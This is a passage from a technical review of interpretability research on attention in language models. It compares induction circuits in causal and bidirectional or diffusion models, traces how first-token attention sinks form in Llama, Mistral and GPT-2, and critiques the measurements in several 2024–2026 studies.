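The bottom-left cell is possible if the model processes each prefix separately. *ENTP* (Ewer, Chae and colleagues, 2024) does this by giving a bidirectional transformer only the tokens up to the current one and recomputing everything when the next token arrives. The input never includes the token being predicted, so bidirectional attention can't reveal it. Generating a text of $n$ tokens takes on the order of $n^3$ operations instead of $n^2$, which is a lot of computation for a large model but manageable for a two-layer one on short sequences.

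Removing the mask in this way would allow a different induction circuit even though the objective stays the same. In A B … A, the earlier A could attend to its right in the first layer and store a record of B. In the second layer, the later A could attend to the earlier A, because the two tokens are identical, and copy the stored B. A causal mask rules this out because the earlier A cannot receive information from B. One would have to train a model without the mask to find out which circuit it learns.

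The WeDLM model of Liu and colleagues could serve as another control, because its blanks can attend to visible tokens on both sides despite the causal mask. Copying from later text should therefore be possible. The next-token pathway could not work in the same form, however, because visible tokens attend only to earlier visible ones, so the source A could not attend to the Y on its right as the blank can. If such a model learned reverse induction, that would show that access to later text is enough, even without full bidirectional attention.

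### Counting mask tokens

Masked diffusion models usually receive no direct input indicating how much of the text is masked. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calls this a standard choice, which also lets users pick any number of denoising steps. *Effective and Efficient Masked Image Generation Models* (2025) describes an explicit time input as theoretically redundant. The mask tokens in the input already show how far denoising has progressed.

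Catruna and Radoi found that their diffusion models compute the share of hidden tokens. They trained a linear probe to predict this share from the residual stream at a single position. Before any attention, the probe had an $R^2$ of about zero, explaining almost none of the variation. After one attention layer, its $R^2$ was 0.82 to 0.91 across six models, at both visible and hidden positions. They call this signal an implicit timestep because the share of hidden tokens corresponds to the time $t$ in the diffusion process.

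A head could compute it in the same way as the causal counting head, if every mask token had the value 1 instead of the BOS token. With even attention, the output at position $i$ is the share of these marked tokens among those it can attend to:

$$\frac{\text{marked tokens in } S_i}{\text{all tokens in } S_i}.$$

| | Causal position signal | Diffusion timestep signal |
|---|---|---|
| Marked token | the BOS token | every mask token |
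| What changes | the number of visible positions grows along the text | the number of mask tokens falls from step to step |
| Output | $1/(i+1)$ at position $i$ | the same share at every position |
| Example | 0.1 at position 9 | 0.25 everywhere, with 128 of 512 tokens hidden |

The model can't use the diffusion signal to locate a token, because the signal is the same at every position. Under a causal mask, the head would measure only the share of hidden tokens so far, which is a poor estimate of the overall share near the start of a text. If 30% of all tokens are hidden at random, the measured share has a standard deviation of 0.14 after ten tokens and 0.02 after 500. Catruna and Radoi did not establish that their models spread attention evenly to measure the share of hidden tokens, but the method is simple and needs only one layer.

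The models also use the signal. When Catruna and Radoi hid more distant tokens without changing those around a blank, the entropy of the prediction (a measure of its uncertainty) rose by 0.29 to 0.45 nats. This is weak evidence, because hiding distant tokens also removes information that could have helped. Their patching experiment is more convincing. They took the part of a heavily masked text's residual stream that encodes the share of hidden tokens and inserted it at the same position in a lightly masked text. This moved the entropy towards that of the heavily masked text in all six models, closing 13 to 88% of the gap (about 40% on average). A change of the same size in a random direction had little effect.

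Induction barely depends on this signal. When the two nearest tokens on each side stayed visible, the two-layer model's score rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71, as masking increased to 90%. It fell to about 0.5 when those neighbours were hidden.

In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) asked LLaDA multiple-choice questions with one-token answers and appended extra mask tokens to the prompt without hiding any text. Accuracy fell by up to 23 percentage points in the base model and 27 in the instruction-tuned one. Appending dots instead lowered accuracy by at most 3 and 10 points, respectively. This would be expected if a large number of mask tokens makes LLaDA's predictions less confident. Piskorz and colleagues instead attribute the drop to mask tokens drawing attention away from relevant text, and their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.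 Fine-tuning the model to give the same answer whatever the number of extra mask tokens recovered much of the accuracy, so the sensitivity is a product of training.

### Evidence from BERT-style encoders

Catruna and Radoi's models have at most three layers and no feed-forward blocks, and the circuit analysis used versions without layer normalization. Large bidirectional models might solve the same task differently. The best evidence that they use a similar circuit comes from protein models, which are bidirectional encoders like BERT.

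*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin et al., 2026) tested ESM-3 (1.4 billion parameters) and ESM-C (600 million) by hiding one amino acid in a segment that occurred twice. Both models recovered it more than 99% of the time when the two copies were identical, and about 79% of the time when the copies differed in places.

The circuit in ESM-3 has the same two main stages as the one in the small diffusion models. Some heads attend a fixed number of places to the left or right, and induction heads in the middle layers then attend from the blank to the matching position in the other copy. Of the 149 heads that consistently mattered for imperfect repeats, 99 were fixed-distance heads, 43 favoured particular amino acids, and only 7 were induction heads. The induction heads were the first group to raise the probability of the correct answer directly.

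The larger circuit also has parts that Catruna and Radoi's models could not have. Feed-forward layers carry much of the information between the fixed-distance heads and the rest of the circuit. Some of their neurons respond to groups of chemically similar amino acids, which probably helps the model handle imperfect repeats. Pomerants and colleagues estimated most of these contributions by approximating patching, so the role of any single head is less certain than in the small models.

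Kantroo and colleagues ran a test on the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 that closely resembles a conflict prompt. In the second copy, they replaced the token that matched the blank with two different tokens, one continuing the match from the left and the other from the right. The model preferred the token on the right when the blank was near the left end of the sequence, and the token on the left when it was near the right end. It had no such preference away from the ends. They suspect that the model relies on the longer matching stretch. That fits a circuit that uses evidence from both sides, because a blank near the left end has most of its matching context on the right.

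ESM-2 is more flexible than the five-token window suggests. It could match two random sequences that agreed only at every other position. It could also match identical stretches of only ten tokens separated by hundreds of unrelated tokens.

Bidirectional access to the text does not guarantee this ability. Kantroo and colleagues tested two other protein models trained to fill in hidden tokens using context from both sides. A model built from convolutions, which combine nearby tokens, copied with near-certainty only when the repeated unit was shorter than about 70 tokens. A model with bidirectional Mamba layers never became fully certain, even after 32 repetitions of a unit of five to nine tokens. Attention can retrieve one distant token exactly, while Mamba layers have to compress the context into a running state. DiffuMamba, which also uses bidirectional Mamba layers, might therefore be weaker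 at induction than LLaDA.

### In-context learning in natural language

Large language models without a causal mask can learn from examples in their prompts. Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, tested DeBERTa, a BERT-style model with 1.5 billion parameters. With one example per task, it averaged 68.4 on a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 68.9 for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. DeBERTa did much worse than GPT-3 at answering factual questions from memory. These behavioural results don't show that DeBERTa relies on induction heads.

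Diffusion models can also use examples that come after the question. Piskorz and colleagues mixed 10 relevant examples with 40 irrelevant ones and moved the question to different places in the prompt. LLaDA and Dream both did best when the relevant examples were close to the question. Dream generally did better with the examples on the left, which is consistent with its origin as an autoregressive model. Accuracy was lowest when the question came first, so these tasks do not fully reproduce the symmetry of the small models' induction scores.

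The best place for the question also depends on the task. *Where to Place the Query?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that LLaDA and Dream solved school mathematics problems best with the question after the examples, and Sudoku puzzles best with the question before them. Across five tasks, accuracy varied with the question's position by a standard deviation of 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points, about as much as it varied with the choice of examples. But moving the question also changed the order in which the models filled in their answers, from almost strictly left to right when the question came last to inwards from both ends when it came first. The effect on accuracy therefore can't be attributed to how well the models copy from either direction.

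Internal evidence from the large diffusion models suggests that they may perform induction. *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* finds heads in the middle and deep layers that often attend to the relevant part of the prompt as the model writes its answer. Retrieved passages raised average scores on knowledge tasks by 25.7 points for LLaDA and 13.2 for Dream, compared with 7.4 and 9.6 for two autoregressive models. But LLaDA had the lowest score without the passages, so it had the most room to improve. Attending to relevant text also does not show that a head is an induction head, which would have to match the context around a blank.

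*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) provides causal evidence for a related process, the recall of facts. Guo and colleagues gave LLaDA sentences that state a fact about a subject, with the answer hidden, and found that the first attention layer moves the wording of the relation, such as *was born in*, into the subject's position. Feed-forward layers 1 to 8 then use the combined representation to retrieve the answer. Letting the subject attend only to the relation in the first layer preserved 84% of that layer's effect. The same process worked in reverse when the object was visible and the subject hidden, and they replicated it in Dream.

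When LLaDA retrieves a fact stored in its weights, the first layer collects context from either side and later layers use it to find the answer, as in the induction circuit. In English the relation usually follows the subject, so a causal mask would prevent the subject's position from receiving information from it. Induction copies from the prompt rather than retrieving stored facts, so this similarity does not establish that LLaDA has the induction circuit.

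The most useful next test would be to ablate induction heads in a large diffusion model and measure the effect on its few-shot learning. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, did this for autoregressive models. In a task where Llama-3-8B had to recognize repeated letter patterns from ten examples, with chance at 50%, ablating the 1% of heads that scored highest for induction lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 59.7%. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it only to 85.9%.

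Selecting induction heads in a diffusion model would first require a new test. Crosbie and Shutova looked for heads that attend from a visible token to whatever followed its earlier occurrence. The new test should measure attention from a blank to the matching token in the other copy of the sequence, both when that copy comes before the blank and when it comes after. The 8-billion-parameter model that Nie and colleagues trained from scratch would be a better subject than Dream, because it can't have inherited its induction heads from an autoregressive model.

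## Interventions on trained causal models

Removing the causal mask from a trained model shows how much its weights rely on the mask, not what the model would have learned without it. *LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha et al., 2024) removed the mask to turn causal models into text encoders, which represent a text as a vector for tasks such as search. Without retraining, Llama-3-8B's average score on 56 datasets fell from 43.98 to 30.56. After 1,000 steps of training with bidirectional attention, the average was 48.84, so the initial drop is not evidence against bidirectional attention.

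Interventions are more informative when they change only what a single token can attend to. Several groups used such interventions in 2026 to study how the position-zero sink forms.

### How the first token becomes a sink

Under a causal mask, the first token's attention output is its own value vector, while every later token receives an average of several. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, trace the position-zero sink to this difference. They describe a circuit in the first two layers that detects the unmixed output and amplifies it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, followed the process down to single neurons in Llama-2-7B:

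1. Attention passes on the first token's value vector unmixed, which makes it an outlier among the attention outputs.
2. An early feed-forward layer amplifies the outlier. In Llama-2-7B, one neuron responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the others, and it writes mostly to a few coordinates of the residual stream.
3. After normalization, one coordinate is about 260 times as large as the average one. The vector therefore points in nearly the same direction whatever the first token is.
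4. The keys computed from this vector are nearly constant too. In many heads, almost all queries align with that key, so later tokens attend to the first one.

When Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token from Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's vector still pointed in nearly the same direction for all inputs after two layers. The first token's vector also grows very long. With BOS in place, Ruscio and colleagues measured a length of 1.1 at the embedding of Llama-3.2-3B, 20 at layer 0 and 594 at layer 5, which is about 14 times the typical length of vectors in the middle of the text. Peng and colleagues suggest that this length is useful because it outweighs whatever the residual stream held about the token's meaning and keeps the direction stable during training, since a sideways change of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one.

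To estimate the initial signal, Peng and colleagues use a simple model in which all value vectors have length 1 and lie on a cone around a common direction $u$:

$$v_i = a\,u + \sqrt{1-a^2}\; s_i .$$

Here $a$ is the cosine between each value vector and $u$, and the $s_i$ are random unit vectors at right angles to $u$. If a token gives weight $p_i$ to token $i$, its attention output $c = \sum_i p_i v_i$ has the expected squared length

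$$\mathbb{E}\lVert c\rVert^2 = a^2 + (1-a^2)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i^2\Big].$$

Averaging preserves the shared part and partly cancels the random parts. (With $a = 0$ and even attention over $m$ tokens, this is the $1/m$ from the earlier calculation with orthogonal vectors.) The first token attends only to itself, so the sum and the length are both 1. The table continues the example for $a = 0.5$ and even attention.

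| Position | Tokens averaged | $\sum_i p_i^2$ | Length of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 63 | 64 | 0.016 | 0.51 |

Peng and colleagues found the same kind of decline in the first layer of three Llama models, again without BOS:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
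| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.05 |

At early positions, the length declines more slowly than it would if attention were spread evenly. With $a$ chosen to match the 8B model's lengths at positions 0 and 64, evenly spread attention would give a length of 0.74 at position 1, but the measured length is 0.82. Uneven attention would explain the difference because it keeps $\sum_i p_i^2$ higher.

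Peng and colleagues' cone model doesn't fit one part of their explanation, the claim that the first token's attention output is more consistent in direction across inputs than the averages at later positions. In the model, the cosine between the output and $u$ is roughly $a$ divided by the output's length, which gives 0.5 at position 0 and 0.98 at position 63, so the later averages are more consistent. Li and colleagues measured the same pattern on random tokens, where the first token's attention output varied far more from input to input than later ones did. The fixed direction therefore has to come from the feed-forward layers, which turn an unusual vector into a constant one.

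### Turning another token into a sink

Li and colleagues tested the mechanism by letting the token at position 10 attend only to itself. Later tokens could still attend to everything before them. The token at position 10 became a new sink in Llama-2-7B, and the same happened to a mid-text token in Llama-3-8B.

This is the most direct causal test of the mask's role because it gives one token the property that the mask gives the first token, and changes nothing else about that token's input. The token keeps its identity, its RoPE position and its visibility to later tokens. Its neighbours at positions 9 and 11 are about as visible but don't become sinks, so visibility can't explain the result. Removing the whole mask, by contrast, changes every token's vector at once, so a weaker sink could have many causes.

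In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five models, using 64-token texts without BOS. They forced the 16th token to attend only to itself and counted the heads with a sink, using Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3.

| Model | Sink on the 16th token, before | After | Sink on the first token, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84.0% | 93.1% | 91.6% |
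| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74.2% | 92.2% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0% | 50.9% | 81.7% | 72.8% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0% | 47.0% | 73.4% | 67.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 15.1% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

In four of the five models, many heads formed a sink on the 16th token, while most kept their sink on the first token. Intervening only in the early layers produced most of the effect, as one would expect if the circuit is in those layers. Kiya and colleagues also gave the first token's key a random RoPE position, but left the queries' RoPE positions unchanged. This hardly weakened the sink in any model (from 92.2% to 91.3% of heads in Llama-3.2-3B).

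Li and colleagues' second intervention leaves the mask alone and changes the token's attention output $o$. They computed the average output $\mu$ for each layer and amplified the token's deviation from it:

$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu).$$

They call this variance amplification, since variance measures how far vectors lie from their mean. As $\lambda$ grew, the token became a dominant sink. Multiplying the whole output $o$ by $\lambda$ did not create one.

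The cone model explains why the two operations differ. With $a = 0.5$, the first token's output has a shared part of length 0.5 and a random part of length 0.87. An even average over 64 tokens has the same shared part, but its random part is only about 0.11. Amplifying the deviation eightfold gives the averaged token the first token's proportions. Multiplying the whole vector by eight enlarges both parts equally, so the random part remains about a fifth of the shared one. The control is therefore evidence against Peng and colleagues' claim that the feed-forward layers respond to the output's length. Length does fall along the sequence, but these layers seem to respond to how much of the output is specific to one token.

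Texts that repeat one token provide another check, because identical tokens share one value vector and their attention outputs are therefore unmixed even though each token attends to many others. Kiya and colleagues found very large activations at every position of such texts in Llama-3.2-3B, with attention spread out. This helps explain why Gu and colleagues saw the first-token sink vanish on repeated tokens, because every position looks like a first position. When Kiya and colleagues inserted one different token at the second or third position, the large activations and sinks appeared only on the tokens before it. This pattern was consistent in three of the five models, but weaker and dependent on the choice of tokens in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B.

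Li and colleagues also tried to prevent the outlier from forming during training. In models with 152 million parameters, they kept softmax and the causal mask but rescaled each head's output to a standard size immediately after averaging. Sinks became much weaker, and average validation loss over four runs fell from 2.78 to 2.74. The result is slightly puzzling because rescaling changes a vector's length but not its proportions. Perhaps a finished circuit depends on the proportions, while length affects whether the circuit forms during training.

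Bidirectional attention would remove this trigger, because no token has to attend only to itself. A bidirectional model could still learn to make a token attend only to itself, but it would need another way to select that token.

### Position leakage after the mask is removed

Ruscio and colleagues removed the whole causal mask to study how absolute position enters RoPE models. They wanted to separate two routes, the softmax denominator $Z_i$ and traces of position in the residual stream. For each head, they fitted the attention scores with one free parameter per distance between tokens, then added the tokens' absolute positions as predictors. They measured the leakage of absolute position as the resulting increase in $R^2$.

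| Model | Leakage with the mask | Without the mask | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 35% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0014 | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0182 | 0.0022 | 12% |

The averages are small because the leakage is concentrated near the start of the sequence. In Llama-3.2-3B, leakage for attending tokens in the first five positions was 0.30 with the mask and 0.11 without it.

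Ruscio and colleagues attribute the leakage that disappears when the mask is removed to the softmax denominator, and the leakage that remains to the residual stream. But they describe leakage as a property of the scores, which a layer computes before applying softmax, so a layer's own denominator can't affect its scores. In the first layer, the scores depend only on the token embeddings and RoPE, so removing the mask can't change them and all the leakage should remain. Yet they report that only about half remained in Mistral's first layer.

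This may be because they fitted something other than the raw scores, such as the logarithm of the attention weights, which does include the denominator. They also report that Llama-3.2-3B kept 50 to 70% of its leakage in every layer but only 35% overall, which is impossible if both figures average the same pairs of tokens. The layer figures may weight positions differently.

If the measurements use raw scores, the whole drop must come from the residual stream. Without the mask, lower layers write different vectors, which change the queries and keys in the layers above. The denominators in those lower layers contribute to this change, but the drop doesn't show how much. If the measurements use attention weights, the denominator can explain some of the drop directly, but the vectors change as well. Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge that adding the two components is an assumption. Their results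 still suggest that most of the leakage in these models depends on the mask, but don't show by which route.

A cleaner test would keep all the vectors from a normal causal run and recompute one layer's attention weights with and without the mask. Any difference would then come from that layer's softmax alone.

Ruscio and colleagues also traced part of the remaining leakage to the first token. With the mask removed, replacing the BOS embedding with that of a random token reduced leakage at the first five positions of Llama-3.2-3B by 40%. They attribute this to the first token having the same vector in every text. But only the mask guarantees that, since without it the first token can attend to all the later tokens.

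### First position or BOS token

When the first token is always BOS, either its position or its identity could make it the sink. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that the sink follows the token, while Peng and colleagues conclude that it can form from position alone. Both groups tested Llama-3.2-1B.

| | Ruscio and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | highest average attention that any head in a layer gives the token | share of heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention, averaged over layers |
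| Text length | 256 tokens | up to 64 tokens |
| Intervention | replace BOS with a random uncommon token, or move BOS to position 8 | remove BOS, so that the text starts with its own first token |
| Result | after replacement, below 0.05 at position 0; after the move, 0.92 at position 8 and 0.59 at position 0 | a fall from 90.3% to 79.5% over all layers, but only from 91.5% to 90.9% from the third layer on |

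Text length doesn't explain the disagreement. Causal attention spread evenly over 256 tokens would give the first token an average of 0.024, so a maximum below 0.05 across heads means that no head in the layer had anything like a sink. That is incompatible with 91% of heads in the same layer giving the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on similar input.

The choice of layer might explain it. Ruscio and colleagues' measure describes one layer at a time, but they don't say which layer these values come from. Peng and colleagues found that removing BOS weakens the sink mainly in the first two layers, so a measurement there could be very low. The uncommon token might also matter, if it fails to trigger the neurons that an ordinary opening word would. That seems less likely, because Llama-3.2-3B consistently formed a sink on the first position when Kiya and colleagues put randomly chosen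 tokens in front of a repeated token.

Some of Ruscio and colleagues' own results also suggest that position matters. When they moved BOS to position 8, position 0 still received 0.59 of a head's attention. For Mistral, they report a value of 0.27 at position 0 normally and "below 0.40" after replacing BOS, which is no evidence that the replacement suppressed anything.

Kiya and colleagues ran a similar test on larger models by swapping BOS with the 16th token. The table gives the share of heads with a sink at each position.

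| Model | First token, normal text | First token, after the swap | BOS at the 16th position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.2% | 91.8% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.8% | 88.6% | 43.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.3% | 16.8% | 63.8% |

In both Llama models, the first position and the BOS token can each produce a sink, even in the same text. A BOS token in 16th place attends to earlier tokens, so its attention output is normally a mixture. Its embedding probably triggers the amplification in another way, since Kiya and colleagues found unusually large activations at that token too. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a similar result with an end-of-sequence token. In both models tested, one with gated attention and one without, a sink formed at the first position without any special token. When an end-of-sequence token was inserted, it became the strongest sink in 88 to 95% of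 cases in the ungated model.

Models trained without BOS also form position-zero sinks, although more slowly. Peng and colleagues trained models of about 1 billion parameters with and without BOS. After 20 billion tokens, 36% of heads had a sink in the model with BOS and 10% in the one without. After 100 billion tokens, the shares were 77% and 80%. Peng and colleagues suggest that BOS speeds up sink formation because the prediction at the first position is then the same for every text, which interferes less with forming the sink.

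To settle the disagreement, one could run the same texts through Llama-3.2-1B four times, with BOS in place, removed, replaced by an uncommon token, and moved to position 8, and report both measures for every layer. If the uncommon token weakens the sink only in the first two layers, the two groups' results are compatible. If the sink is also missing from later layers, the circuit depends more on the token than Peng and colleagues believe.

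A further test would be to let the first token attend to later ones while keeping the mask for all other tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026) already does this for the BOS token during prompt processing to influence the output of vision-language models. In a text without BOS, making the same edit from the first layer on should weaken the sink if the unmixed output creates it.

### Mistral and GPT-2

Mistral-7B is a clear exception to the position-based circuit. When Peng and colleagues removed BOS, the share of heads with a first-token sink fell from 87.5% to 1.9%. In Kiya and colleagues' test, forcing another token to attend only to itself had little effect. Mistral's sink apparently depends on the BOS embedding.

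Mistral doesn't seem to need its BOS sink on short texts, because its loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, when BOS was absent. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training with a sliding window, in which later tokens can't attend to the first one. The window may be part of the reason, but Gu and colleagues' sliding-window models still formed first-token sinks for tokens near the start of the text. Nobody has trained two versions of Mistral that differ only in the window. Diffusion language models also tolerate losing their sinks far better than autoregressive models do, according to Rulli and colleagues.

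GPT-2 forms its sink by yet another mechanism. Besides its learned position vectors, it has a learned query bias, a constant vector $b_Q$ that it adds to every query. The attention score therefore contains the term

$$b_Q \cdot (W_K x_j),$$

which raises or lowers the score of token $j$ by the same amount for every attending token. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that this term is exceptionally large for the first token. The first feed-forward layer turns the first position vector into one with extreme values in three coordinates, and the key matrix maps those coordinates onto the query bias.

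The experiments tested each part on 300 texts of 40 tokens, using the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Normally, tokens in the second half of each text gave the first token 56% of their attention in layers 4 to 11.

| Intervention | Attention on the first token, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| Set the query biases to zero | 44.7% |
| Give the first token the second position vector | 3.0% |
| Remove all position vectors | 17.5% |
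| Swap the processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 6.2% |
| Swap the raw position vectors in the same place | 99.0% |
| Skip all feed-forward layers | 50.3% |
| Block the three extreme coordinates in the key matrix | 65.2% |
| Block three random coordinates | 100.0% |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 99.7% |

The attention sink depends on the first token's position vector and hardly at all on the token's identity. The two swaps show that later layers use the position signal only after the feed-forward layer has processed it. The causal mask was in place throughout, so even in GPT-2 the first token's attention output contained nothing from other tokens. This was not enough to maintain a strong sink once the position vectors were removed.

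GPT-2's position vectors would still mark the first token if the mask were removed, so its sink may depend less on the mask than Llama's does. Ran-Milo and colleagues did not test this, but they point out that each component of the GPT-2 circuit is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks. They conclude that sinks form during training from whatever components are available. A causal mask always provides one such component, a first token that is not mixed with others because it can attend only to itself.

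### Turning causal models into encoders

Removing the mask from only some layers gives more detailed evidence about where it matters. *Look Both Ways and No Sink* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this to turn language models into text encoders without retraining them. In the 22-layer TinyLlama, attention is fairly dispersed in the first three layers and concentrates on the first token from the fourth layer onward. When Lin and colleagues made the upper layers bidirectional, the sink stayed on the first token. Making nearly all the layers bidirectional, including some of the first three, drastically changed the attention patterns and sharply reduced performance.

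This fits the circuit that Peng, Li and their colleagues later described. The early layers give the first token its large, constant vector before the upper layers run, so removing the mask in the upper layers doesn't undo it. Removing the mask in the early layers, however, changes the input that the circuit depends on.

The sink was unhelpful for encoding. Lin and colleagues got better results by making some upper layers bidirectional and stopping other tokens in those layers from attending to the first token. The best variant added ordinary bidirectional layers below them. The table shows results for E5-Mistral, a Mistral model already trained to produce text embeddings. The first score is an average over 15 embedding tasks, and the second measures how well a simple classifier uses the model's vectors to find names in text.

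| Version of E5-Mistral | Embedding tasks | Finding names |
|---|---|---|
| Original causal mask | 68.4 | 57.9 |
| Some upper layers bidirectional | 70.9 | 74.8 |
| The same, with the first token hidden in those layers | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| Best combination of both kinds of layer | 74.0 | 85.2 |

Lin and colleagues used validation data to choose the number of converted layers for each task. The scores measure encoding, so they don't show that hiding the sink would help a model generate text.

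Hiding the first token in every layer moved the attention sink to the second token, and hiding the first two moved it to the third. Lin and colleagues suggest that RoPE depends only on relative positions, so the second token effectively becomes the first. They had no theory for why the sink doesn't move when they hide the first token only in the upper layers.

The circuit could explain both results. If the first token is hidden in the early causal layers, the second token can attend only to itself, so its output is unmixed and the circuit amplifies it. If the first token is hidden only in the upper layers, the second token has already mixed its value with the first token's in the lower layers, so it never receives the large vector and no new sink forms.

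Mistral is also unusual in that removing its mask without any training raised its average embedding score, which BehnamGhader and colleagues found went from 42.46 to 46.86. Its internal vectors stayed very similar with and without the mask, while those of Llama-2-7B changed greatly. BehnamGhader and colleagues speculate that Mistral's training included some bidirectional attention, perhaps over a prefix. Another possibility is that Mistral tolerates losing the mask because it relies on the BOS embedding, which remains recognizable without one. Kiya and colleagues' swap is evidence against this, because a BOS token in the middle of a text became a sink in more of Llama-2-7B's heads than of Mistral's.

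Later work still looks for ways to make encoders without retraining. *KV-Embedding* (Tang and Yang, 2026), for example, re-routes keys and values inside the model. But even retraining doesn't necessarily remove the effects of the original mask. The developers of NV-Embed-V2 made it by converting a causal model to bidirectional attention and then training it extensively. When Lin and colleagues hid the first token in some of its upper layers, its score for finding names rose from 70.7 to 85.9, most likely because the model had kept a sink on that token from its causal training.

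## Attention sinks observed in diffusion language models

Researchers found attention sinks in bidirectional transformers, first in BERT and later in image models, years before diffusion language models had billions of parameters. Sinks therefore do not require a causal mask. In BERT they seem to do almost nothing, while in image models they collect information from the whole input, which the first token under a causal mask cannot do.

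### Sinks in BERT and vision transformers

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) measured attention in all 144 heads of BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Each passage starts with the special token [CLS] and has a separator token, [SEP], after each of its two parts. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the two separators, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. Early layers favoured [CLS], and the last layers favoured full stops and commas.

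The separators seem to give heads a way to do nothing. In one head that links direct objects to their verbs, most words that aren't nouns attend to [SEP]. From layer 5 on, small changes in the attention on [SEP] hardly affect BERT's loss. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, adds that special tokens look less important once the attention weights are multiplied by the lengths of the vectors they apply to.

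The separators also put more than 90% of their own attention on themselves and each other. BERT thus learned something close to what a causal mask forces on the first token, which can attend only to itself. Clark and colleagues suggest that attention goes to [SEP] and [CLS] because they are in every input and BERT's training never hides them.

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the patches in DINOv2, a large image model, had output vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These patches lay mostly in uniform background areas and appeared as peaks in the attention maps. A linear probe identified the position of an ordinary patch 41.7% of the time, but that of a long-vector patch only 22.8% of the time. The long-vector patches were much better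 for classifying the whole image. On a test of aircraft types, a classifier using one long-vector patch was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary patch. DINOv2 apparently discards the local content of uninformative patches and uses the space to store information about the whole image.

Darcet and colleagues trained models with extra learnable tokens, called registers, and found that one register was enough to remove the long vectors from the patches. According to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, registers can themselves become sinks, so adding them may move a sink rather than remove it. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to particular neurons and edits those neurons' activations in an already trained model. Li and colleagues similarly traced Llama-2's first-token sink to a single neuron.

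Softmax and bidirectional attention don't always produce such tokens. The original DINO model had none, and in DINOv2 they appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of training.

### Sinks in LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA

Rulli and colleagues looked for sinks in three masked diffusion models: LLaDA-8B, Dream-7B and MMaDA-8B, a multimodal model that its developers trained from LLaDA. For each head and denoising step, they computed the average attention $\bar A_j$ that token $j$ receives from all $S$ tokens in the sequence. The token counts as a sink if

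$$\bar A_j > \frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \bar A_k + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = 3 .$$

No token could pass this test as written, because an average of attention weights can't exceed 1. The threshold makes sense if they summed the weights instead of averaging them. The sums for all tokens then add up to $S$, so a token needs about four times an even share to qualify. That is about 6% of the attention in a sequence of 64 tokens and 1% in a sequence of 400. Gu and colleagues required 30% in their work on causal models, so the two studies' sink counts aren't comparable. The test still excluded at least 96% of the tokens in 64-token sequences.

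Rulli and colleagues recorded which tokens served as sinks in 30 generated texts of 128 tokens. All three models had sinks, which could appear anywhere in the text.

| Share of detected sinks | LLaDA | Dream | MMaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newline token | 36.8% | 9.0% | 18.0% |
| Mask token | 36.6% | 32.1% | 16.6% |

LLaDA's remaining sinks were often on punctuation, spaces and end-of-sequence tokens. It had several sinks in the shallower layers and only one or two per layer in the deeper ones. In some heads of the deepest layers, the mask tokens attended to one sink and the visible tokens to another.

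The figures for mask tokens are weak evidence that sinks form disproportionately on them, because mask tokens make up much of the sequence during generation. If a model fills in 128 mask tokens one at a time, an average of 64.5 remain at each step. With a 50-token prompt, that is 36% of the sequence, almost exactly the share of LLaDA's sinks that were mask tokens. The newline figure is much stronger evidence of a disproportionate share, since newlines make up a small part of ordinary text.

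*Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* reports very different shares: 61.1% for newlines, 28.7% for end-of-text tokens and only 2.1% for mask tokens. One likely reason is that the paper averages attention over all heads in a layer before looking for sinks, so a token that is a sink in only a few heads isn't counted. The high share of end-of-text tokens could also mean that many of the generated texts contained a lot of padding.

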